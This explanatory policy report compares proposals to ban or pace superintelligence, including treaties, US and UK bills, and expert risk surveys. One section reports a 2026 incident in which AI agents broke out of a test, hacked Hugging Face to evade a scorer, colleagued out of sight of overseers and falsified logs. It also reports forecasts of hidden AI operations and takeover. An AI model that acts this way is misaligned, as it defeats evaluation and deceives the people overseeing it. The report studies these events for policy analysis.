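# Hard questions for policies that would prevent superintelligence, and where researchers disagree

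## What prevention proposals would do

Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence or ASI, is AI that would be substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several companies are trying. Leahy and Alfour name OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that have publicly announced this goal, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay for the campaign group ControlAI. Since 2025, legislators in Washington and London, a research institute and several advocates have drafted laws, a treaty and a public declaration meant to stop these companies. These are prevention policies, which would keep anyone from building superintelligence, at least until certain conditions hold. Most AI regulation instead tries to manage systems once they exist.

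Supporters fear that developers would lose control of a system more capable than themselves, and that humanity could lose power over its own affairs or die out. Some opponents think this danger is remote or exaggerated. Others take it seriously but expect a ban to fail, or to work only in the countries that obey it.

### How companies make frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable AI systems at any given time. Each is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, computers feed the network a passage of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of words, the network can write, translate and program. Developers then train it further using worked examples, human ratings and problems with checkable answers,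 a step called post-training. Running the finished model is called inference. Inference once needed relatively little computing power, but current models work through long chains of reasoning before they answer, and companies run many copies at once as agents. More computing power therefore now adds to ability during inference as well as training.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10^25 FLOP, and about 30 had passed that mark by 2025, according to the *Summary* of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Runs of this size need thousands of specialised chips. Policy documents often count these in "H100-equivalents", after the Nvidia H100, which performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its best.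 Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Nearly every prevention proposal relies on that narrow supply chain, because chip factories are harder to copy than software.

The fourth ingredient is algorithms, the methods used to train models. Better algorithms produce the same ability with less computation. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent now costs about $73. Some of that drop may come from better chips, but a fixed limit on computing power would still allow more capable models as algorithms improve.

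Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that equals human reasoning, and superintelligence means AI that surpasses it (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The distinction is hard to apply because, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre points out in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, machines with some kind of general intelligence already exist and people will never all agree on when AGI has arrived. President Trump has added to the confusion by proposing to call AI in general "superintelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake.

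### Prevention, pacing and resilience

Pacing policies slow frontier AI development or set conditions for it to continue, without prohibiting what it might eventually produce. For example, a rule could require a company to pass a government review before it trains its next model. Resilience policies let development continue and strengthen society's defences against its consequences, for instance by securing power grids against AI-driven hacking.

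Actual proposals do not always fit one category. The American bill described below combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI, which is a form of pacing. MIRI's proposed treaty would prevent superintelligence, but it also aims to gain time for resilience and for alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, two other House members, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. It would not restrict the building of more powerful models.

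Senator Bernie Sanders has also proposed a moratorium on new data centres, which ControlAI considers a poor substitute for prevention. Leahy and Alfour argue that companies would respond by improving their algorithms, using the data centres they already have, or building abroad. They also call a ban in one country unilateral disarmament.

### The main proposals

Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published the most detailed treaty text in November 2025. It would start as an agreement between the United States and China, with other countries joining later. Each signatory would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23. Developers would have to report runs above 10^22 in advance and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Owners of clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, hardware worth very roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them into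 monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running continuously would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an exempt cluster could exceed the training limit only slowly. The treaty would also control or ban some research, including work that sharply reduces the computation a general-purpose model needs. It would still allow medical diagnosis and other narrow applications.

An Executive Council would run the agreement by unanimous vote, giving the United States and China a veto each. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, monitor training runs and update the thresholds. The draft permits cyber or military strikes, as a last resort, on facilities developing superintelligence.

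Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described a permanent ban and a temporary pause. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. It would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call adds that firms would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

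The definition of what would be banned changed between the early summary and the published bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI. The published bill covers systems that outperform humans in most domains, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, which may matter more in practice. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) compares this trait with the sponsors' own claim, in a press release, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If the sponsors are right about the models, the bill as written would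 outlaw systems already in use. Casar has correctly said that the bill would not pause all AI, but that does not address whether it would ban these systems.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drew it up, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The group's full draft from May, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, shows the design, though the version before Parliament may differ in detail. The draft defines superintelligence by a system's ability to neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police, and it contains no FLOP figure. Developing such a system would be a crime, and so would working on automated AI research. The Home Secretary would monitor large suppliers of computing power, send in inspectors and order companies to stop. The offences would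 apply to the government itself but not to activity wholly abroad, so the draft also obliges the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban.

ControlAI's wider campaign calls for that worldwide ban. Leahy and Alfour think it is wise for any country to outlaw superintelligence on its own. But because chips and current AI systems have military and economic uses, they want international limits on these to take effect only once a critical mass of countries has joined. The British draft does not fit this position perfectly. It only monitors computing power, but its restrictions on automated research and dangerous skills would begin three months after the bill became law, whatever other countries did.

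Aguirre's plan is the most permissive on training. He would have governments cap the total computation behind any AI model's output at 10^27 FLOP, and the speed at which a model runs at 10^20 FLOP per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. Among the proposals with numbers, only his limits inference. Below the caps, he would rely on licences and strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if no one proves fault. Liability would be heaviest for systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. He expects to enforce some of the rules through the chips, since makers can build in features that report a chip's location or disable it unless its licence is renewed. A US-China agreement would extend the caps abroad.

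The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Aguirre. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The statement is not binding and does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists.

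| Proposal | Who is bound | What stops | For how long | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Signatory states, starting with the US and China | Training above 10^24 FLOP; some research; large unmonitored clusters | No end date; review every three years; exit on 12 months' notice | Coalition Technical Body and Executive Council, with national agencies |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Any person or entity under US law | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits; for a time, work on systems at or above 10^25 FLOP | Ban permanent; pause until the new department has staff and rules | Department of Artificial Intelligence |
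| UK bill (ControlAI draft) | Anyone acting in the UK, including the government | Superintelligence; automated AI research; improvement of listed dangerous skills | No expiry date | Home Secretary and the courts |
| ControlAI's campaign | All countries, by treaty | Superintelligence; precursors under monitoring and limits | No end date; shared limits start when enough countries join | States, through mutual verification and sanctions |
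| *Keep the Future Human* | Companies, through the jurisdictions that host their AI | Models above 10^27 FLOP in total or 10^20 FLOP a second | Indefinite, with adjustable caps | National regulators, backed by controls on chips |
| 2025 Statement | Nobody | Superintelligence | Until scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |

The highest of the three limits on training computation is a thousand times the lowest. MIRI's limit is a tenth of the threshold that GPT-4 was the first model to pass, so it would forbid anyone to train another GPT-4, a model from 2023. Aguirre's is a hundred times that threshold. Much of the gap comes from how each side expects superintelligence to arrive. MIRI worries that better algorithms will make a modest training run dangerous, so it wants a wide margin. Aguirre would allow powerful general models and manage them, and he intends his hard cap to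 prevent a runaway advance beyond them.

### Who supports prevention, and where the bills stand

The American bill is unlikely to become law in this Congress, which Republicans control, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report. It will lapse if it has not passed when the session ends in early January 2027. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The bill's endorsers include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer, speaking for himself and not the company, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present path.

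Worry about superintelligence does not always lead to support for a ban. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the problem seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Casar has acknowledged that critics inside and outside the industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. In the next Congress, he wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. Reason reports that he thinks it could draw Republican votes.

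The sponsors' September announcement cited an incident involving OpenAI agents. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand of the agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment.

The British bill has wider political backing and equally poor prospects. Sobel used a procedure called the Ten Minute Rule, in which MPs who are not ministers get a brief speech to argue for a bill of their own. Such bills rarely pass without government support, and the government has refused it. The Next Web's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to reconsider and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue a treaty. That number is a better measure of support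 for a ban than the over 100 parliamentarians ControlAI cites for its campaign, because ControlAI asks only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" in its *Campaign Statement*.

*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security risks. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently agree on the principle that humans always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A government could accept that principle and still let companies pursue superintelligence, as long as the companies claimed they could control it.

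Public opinion looks more favourable to prevention. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and reported that 64% thought developers should either never create superhuman AI or wait until it had been proved safe and controllable. Only about 5% favoured the existing course of fast development with little regulation. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition at the time. More importantly, the 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want proof of safety first, and many of the second group might be content with a strict licensing law. Neither answer mentions China, or a limit low enough to stop new versions of products that people already use. The survey is therefore good evidence that Americans are uneasy about superintelligence, but weak evidence that they would support any particular bill.

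### What a drafter has to decide

Anyone who sets out to write a prevention policy, or to judge one, faces roughly these decisions:

1. Is the danger great enough, and near enough, to justify prevention, or would pacing or resilience do?
2. What should the law forbid: a capability, as in the British draft, an amount of computation, a kind of research, or some mixture? And what would have to be true before anyone lifted the ban?
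3. How will inspectors find out whether a data centre is training a forbidden model?
4. Who lowers the limits as algorithms improve, and how quickly can they act?
5. Should a country begin alone, as Sanders and Casar propose, or wait until the United States and China can stop together?
6. What happens to a company, or a nuclear-armed state, that carries on regardless?
7. How much medical and scientific progress is the policy worth, and how much surveillance and government power will people accept for it?

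A very low compute threshold, meant to guard against better algorithms, also brings many more computers under inspection. MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100-equivalents is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. With a high threshold, only a few large companies need watching, but the margin for error shrinks with every improvement in algorithms.

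## Judging whether the danger calls for prevention

A ban on superintelligence would delay useful technology and require inspecting a great deal of computing. Its supporters therefore have to show both that the danger is grave and that milder remedies would fail to contain it. Many opponents already accept that the danger is grave, so much of the argument is about whether milder remedies would be enough.

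### The case for a ban

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that bans are not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology. They make an exception for superintelligence because it may arrive soon, nobody knows how to align it, a failure could be permanent, and nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system.

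On timing, they point out that in five years AI went from failing to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions. A few more years like that could carry it past human ability in nearly every field. Progress would be even faster if AI took over AI research. Independent forecasters they cite gave median dates between 2028 and 2033 for when that would happen, and substantially superhuman systems might follow within months or a few years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks the process has begun. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He has a commercial interest in making his products sound powerful, but he made the claim to argue for slowing down.

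The claim that alignment is unsolved starts from how models are trained. Training sets a model's weights automatically, so developers cannot insert a goal directly, and no one can read the weights well enough to explain a particular choice or predict what the model will do in unfamiliar conditions. Scher and colleagues add that companies have failed at much easier problems. Users can still get models to do things they were trained to refuse by wording the request the right way, and models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks (reward hacking). According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His statement supports a slowdown more clearly than a ban.

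Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars, cyberattacks and biological weapons, but that a system able to take power permanently would leave no chance to try again. They also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems that capable, so engineers could not learn from their mistakes in the usual way.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett made an early proposal for developers to stop together when a model fails a safety test. They accept that new abilities can emerge unintentionally and unpredictably as models grow. If tests could reliably show that the next model is safe, a law could let companies advance one model at a time. MIRI does not think tests can do this, which is one reason its training limit is below the level of GPT-4.

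Scher and colleagues then make the value judgement that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. The comparison supports strict rules, but governments license nuclear reactors rather than ban them. Licensing is useful when inspectors can tell a safe reactor from an unsafe one, and the case for banning superintelligence depends on there being no equivalent inspection for AI.

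The size of the risk therefore cannot by itself determine whether prevention is warranted. Suppose one legislator thinks unrestricted development carries a 20% risk, which pacing would reduce to 1%. Another thinks the risk is 5% and that only a ban would reduce it. The second legislator is less worried but has the better reason to vote for a ban. By that legislator's estimates, a ban could remove up to five percentage points of risk that pacing would leave in place, compared with at most one point by the first legislator's estimates.

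### What experts estimate

The figure that campaigners cite most often comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). In autumn 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. In one question, they asked respondents to suppose that AI could outperform humans at every task, and to assign probabilities to outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. About 38% gave at least a 10% chance to the worst category, for which the survey question listed human extinction as an example. With other wordings of the question, that share was as high as 51%.

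A more direct question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer among 1,321 respondents was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. A legislator who trusted every respondent equally would use the mean, since the chance of disaster across several equally credible forecasts is their average. A legislator who suspected that the extreme answers were careless would prefer the median. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the risk at around 10%, which is between the median and the mean.

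These figures have serious limits. The direct question sets no date and does not distinguish an AI that escapes control from a person who uses AI to kill. It also leaves respondents to guess what governments will do in the meantime. Other answers in the survey changed greatly with small changes in wording. When asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, they gave 2116. Grace and colleagues also warn that expertise in AI research does not make someone a good forecaster.

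The worried respondents did not necessarily want a ban. About 68% of the whole sample thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and almost half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better, but they broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have higher priority.

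The survey is also three years old. A newer one, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked an audience at Harvard an adapted version of the direct question before a talk on extinction, and the mean answer was 50.5%. This doesn't show that expert opinion has tripled, because people who attend such a talk are likely to be worried already. The organisers also added a reference to "unimpeded" development and had people choose from ranges instead of giving their own number.

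Individual experts differ far more than these averages suggest. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it near zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Supporters of prevention can argue that the median estimate would rise if more researchers knew the arguments. But people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the finding does not show that the arguments change people's minds. The survey figures are good evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, but they are too unreliable to use in a cost-benefit calculation.

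### What the 2026 incidents add

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them on hacking exercises. OpenAI and two independent research organisations published reports on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One of the two, the AI testing group METR, found that about 700 agents took part over six days. Around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*).

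Cotra (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automated scorer, so that they could keep it from detecting how they had cheated. The agents already had a general method for producing the answers. According to early accounts, they were stealing the answers, and Cotra had assumed the same before she joined the investigation. Some agents ran experiments that risked their own tasks but helped the others. In about 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues examined, an agent had made the log show one command while it ran another.

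Sceptics blame the test more than the model. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* explains that OpenAI had told the model to "pursue advanced exploitation" and that a flaw in the test environment gave it access to the internet. Recorded Future, which sells security services, blames governance in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem and objects to accounts that describe the agents as if they were people.

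They are right that better isolation might have prevented the attack. But an instruction to hack the target of an exercise does not explain the efforts to deceive the scorer or the cooperation between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. METR has also documented dozens of other cases, across all the major AI companies, in which agents plainly violated the intentions of developers or users, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

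The incidents are strong evidence that current training does not reliably produce agents that do what their developers want. They also suggest that nobody can foresee such behaviour well, since the scale of the July attack surprised even a specialist. They are much weaker evidence of a risk of irreversible disaster. The damage was small, nobody was hurt, and investigators could reconstruct most of what happened. The agents were trying to get a high score on a test, and nothing in the reports shows a lasting goal of taking power.

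Cotra thinks that within about six months of her August essay, frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She can imagine such an operation recruiting later models and eventually taking control of the company. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Both forecasts assume that capability will grow faster than safeguards, but legislators can check them against events by the autumn of 2027.

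### Resilience

The most thorough alternative to the whole argument for prevention is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The two computer scientists consider AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, and expect it to transform society slowly and under human control. In slides of the same title based on the essay, Narayanan separates invention, in which a laboratory develops a method, from innovation, in which companies build products on it, and diffusion, in which people and institutions adapt to those products. A capable model can score well on tests and still be far from a useful product. If each stage takes time, society can watch for failures and strengthen its defences along the way.

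Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that superintelligence may come soon. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online rebuttal, they also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They expect people to spend more and more of their working time controlling AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they present their position and the belief in superintelligence as rival worldviews, each of which can seem self-evident to those who hold it. They found it strange that some readers adopted their view because one new model, GPT-5, was disappointing. People should be equally cautious about abandoning that view because of one alarming incident.

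Supporters of prevention can accept much of this argument when the danger is people misusing AI. Better defenses for hospitals, banks and power grids would help against criminals with or without a ban, and MIRI wants its treaty to allow time for that work. But slow adoption protects society only from systems that must be adopted before they can do harm. The July agents acted during a developer's own test, before any customer had used them.

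AI companies themselves have adopted AI quickly. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that models could hardly produce a sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at the leading developers. Adoption matters most in this industry if AI is to speed up its own development. Defenders of Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that writing code is only part of research, and that a properly sealed test environment is the sort of ordinary defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research would help to settle this disagreement, unlike data on how quickly hospitals buy software.

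Some people who favour restrictions think resilience would matter mainly after those restrictions had worked. In an essay published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a contributor asked about resilience replied that survival probably requires international limits on AI "that can outthink us" until alignment catches up. The essay makes this point before turning to the hope that people will prove resilient.

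### Using AI to solve alignment

Another plan is to have AI solve alignment, which is still an unsolved problem. A company would train a model about as capable as a good human researcher, supervise it closely, and run many copies on alignment problems. Their results would help the company align a somewhat stronger model, which would do the next round of research. In 2023, OpenAI set up a team to pursue a version of this plan, but disbanded it the following year. Backers of the plan reject the premise that alignment will remain unsolved when superintelligence arrives.

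The plan to use AI models for alignment research can work only if a model becomes useful for that research before it becomes dangerous, and if its supervisors recognise bad work. Alignment research also has to gain at least as much from the extra labour as capability research does, or capabilities will advance faster than alignment.

Prevention advocates doubt all of this. The skills that let a model run alignment experiments also let it design stronger models, and Scher and colleagues want to stop development before any system can automate AI research. The July incident also suggests that supervision is hard. Cotra and her fellow investigators were looking for misbehaviour, yet they found the manipulated logs only on their second-to-last day. A slanted result in alignment research might be even harder to catch, because there would be no known correct answer to compare it with.

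The best reply is that humans can use work from a source they do not trust if they can check it. A mathematical proof is easier to verify than to find, and the same may hold for some alignment results, such as a flaw that one model finds in another. Researchers could measure how well humans check such work by planting errors in AI-written alignment studies and counting how many human reviewers catch. A high detection rate on hard, realistic examples would considerably weaken the case for a ban.

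A rule could also favour alignment over capability. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research aimed at improving future models' capabilities, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). As described, the policy would let the model work on alignment in the meantime, though two weeks is very little time for research. ControlAI's draft for Britain makes work on automated AI research a crime. To keep this remedy available, a drafter would need to write an exception for alignment, and inspectors would have to distinguish alignment research from capability research that uses many of the same methods.

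### Pacing

Pacing has gained the most support inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories are asking for preparation and not for a slowdown now. They think competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, a problem Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also describes. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability is developed within a jurisdiction, and suggests that the United States might start with its own companies.

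Amodei went further in September and called for slower progress. He wanted outside evaluators to have employee-like access to every frontier company, followed by common limits among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as verification allows. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He compared studying those models to learn about dangerous AI to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn more from today's models, and that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

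In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into principles for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, and limits on both recursive self-improvement and the pace of the whole industry. As Stanton reports, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step. Companies would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors. Anthropic has also delayed its next training run from November to January to improve security and alignment.

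Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company was ahead in the race he wanted to slow. Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation, because one company that defects could endanger everyone.

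Congress has three bills that would put parts of this into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original FRONTIER Act in July to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes its federal rules as a minimum that states could add to.

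All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They differ in what else they require.

| Bill | Who tests models | What a company must satisfy | Limit on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | No direct limit |
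| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | No direct limit |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Federal safety standards, before internal or external use | Regulator may cap growth in capabilities or inputs and require human oversight |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to prevention. Hashim and colleagues think its oversight power would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. The Act also covers internal use, which a rule about public release would miss. But the July agents escaped during a test, so a rule that requires testing before use would also need to require that the testing be done safely.

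The bill's timetable is a larger weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would begin after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, well after the date by which Amodei fears a swarm could take over the internet. The bill is also far from certain to become law. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto whatever they pass.

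The government can already hold models back without a new law. In 2026, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities, as Fortune (2026) reports. Supporters of prevention doubt that officials will know when to use such powers. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. An evaluator can report that a model failed a test, but a model that passes may be safe or may just behave well when it detects a test. If evaluators cannot tell which, a slower pace would bring the industry to the same danger a year or two later.

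Advocates of pacing disagree that dangerous capability will arrive without usable warning. They think evaluators who watch training from the inside will see trouble developing, and that each generation of models will teach researchers something about the next. Amodei's comparison with bacteria supports them on one point, since a halt in 2023 would have left researchers with only weak models to study. But he also calls the current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. If so, researchers would have plenty to study during a halt that began now, and the need for better models to study is a poor reason to keep training stronger ones.

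His other objections are stronger. A halt would postpone medical and economic benefits, and authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that the political will for a global agreement does not yet exist. Their plan would reach a full halt in stages. Some of the tools requested in the July letter would also be useful in its early stages, so a legislator can fund them without first deciding between pacing and prevention.

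The remaining choice is whether to let companies keep training stronger models while the tools are under development. That depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference, while Scher and colleagues think the work may take decades. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. A pacing law should turn that promise into a published test that someone outside the company applies.

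## Writing the prohibition and the conditions for lifting it

A prohibition needs two published tests, one for companies to know which systems they may not build and one for governments to know when to lift the ban. Loose wording is especially risky because the penalties are severe. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a person could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar liken to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Investigators in a nuclear case can weigh and analyse material such as enriched uranium, but superintelligence has no equivalent, so drafters have to choose something else to measure.

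### What a law can measure

The obvious way to define the banned systems is by capability. A law can ban any system that performs better than humans, however its developer built it, which is close to what supporters of a ban fear. But no single person is good at most things, so a court would have to decide whether "human performance" means that of an average adult, a trained professional or the best person in each field. Current models would do very differently against each standard.

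The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* describes one attempt to settle the comparison, a framework that defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". The framework adapts psychological tests designed for people, covers ten areas of thinking, and gives each system a score from 0 to 100%. A statute could require such a test before release, but current models have very uneven abilities. If the ten areas counted equally, a model with full marks in seven and none in three would score 70%, the same as a model that was fairly good at everything, though it might be much more dangerous. A developer could also leave one weakness in place to stay within the law and fix it later. Sanders and Casar's early summary tried to prevent this by including any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the banned level, but it did not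 explain what counts as easy.

Other definitions name the outcome that the law is meant to stop. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, written with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, covers systems that could defeat the state, and the Sanders-Casar bill covers systems that could destroy or disempower humanity. Few people would defend a right to build such systems, so this wording is probably the easiest to pass. It is also very hard to enforce in time, because nobody can prove conclusively that a system can overthrow a government until it has done so. Evaluators can test parts of the ability earlier, for example by having a model break into a replica of a power company's network, but the developer's lawyers could always argue that those parts do not amount to the full ability. Apparently to address this difficulty, the British bill restricts the precursors of superintelligence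 as well as superintelligence itself.

Training computation is much easier to check in advance. Ten thousand H100s working at 40% of their peak speed take about a month to perform 10^25 operations. An inspector who knows the number of chips and the running time can estimate the total before the model exists, and a prosecutor would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. But the total is a poor guide to what a model can do. A limit on computation would stop a very large weather model, which could not disempower anyone. It could miss a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, and it would miss more and more capable models as algorithms improved, unless someone kept lowering it. A training limit also doesn't cover ability that comes from longer reasoning during inference.

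A law could also forbid companies to try to build superintelligence, whatever they have achieved so far. Prosecutors could easily find evidence of intent today because several companies have announced the goal. After such a law passed, those companies would stop announcing it and could do much the same work under another name. A ban on trying would also miss a company that built superintelligence by accident. According to Reason, the Sanders-Casar bill addresses this by punishing recklessness as well as intent. In criminal law, recklessness generally means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk, so the rule would cover a company that ignored its own alarming test results. It would also worry honest engineers, because everyone who trains frontier models knows that they sometimes turn out more capable than expected.

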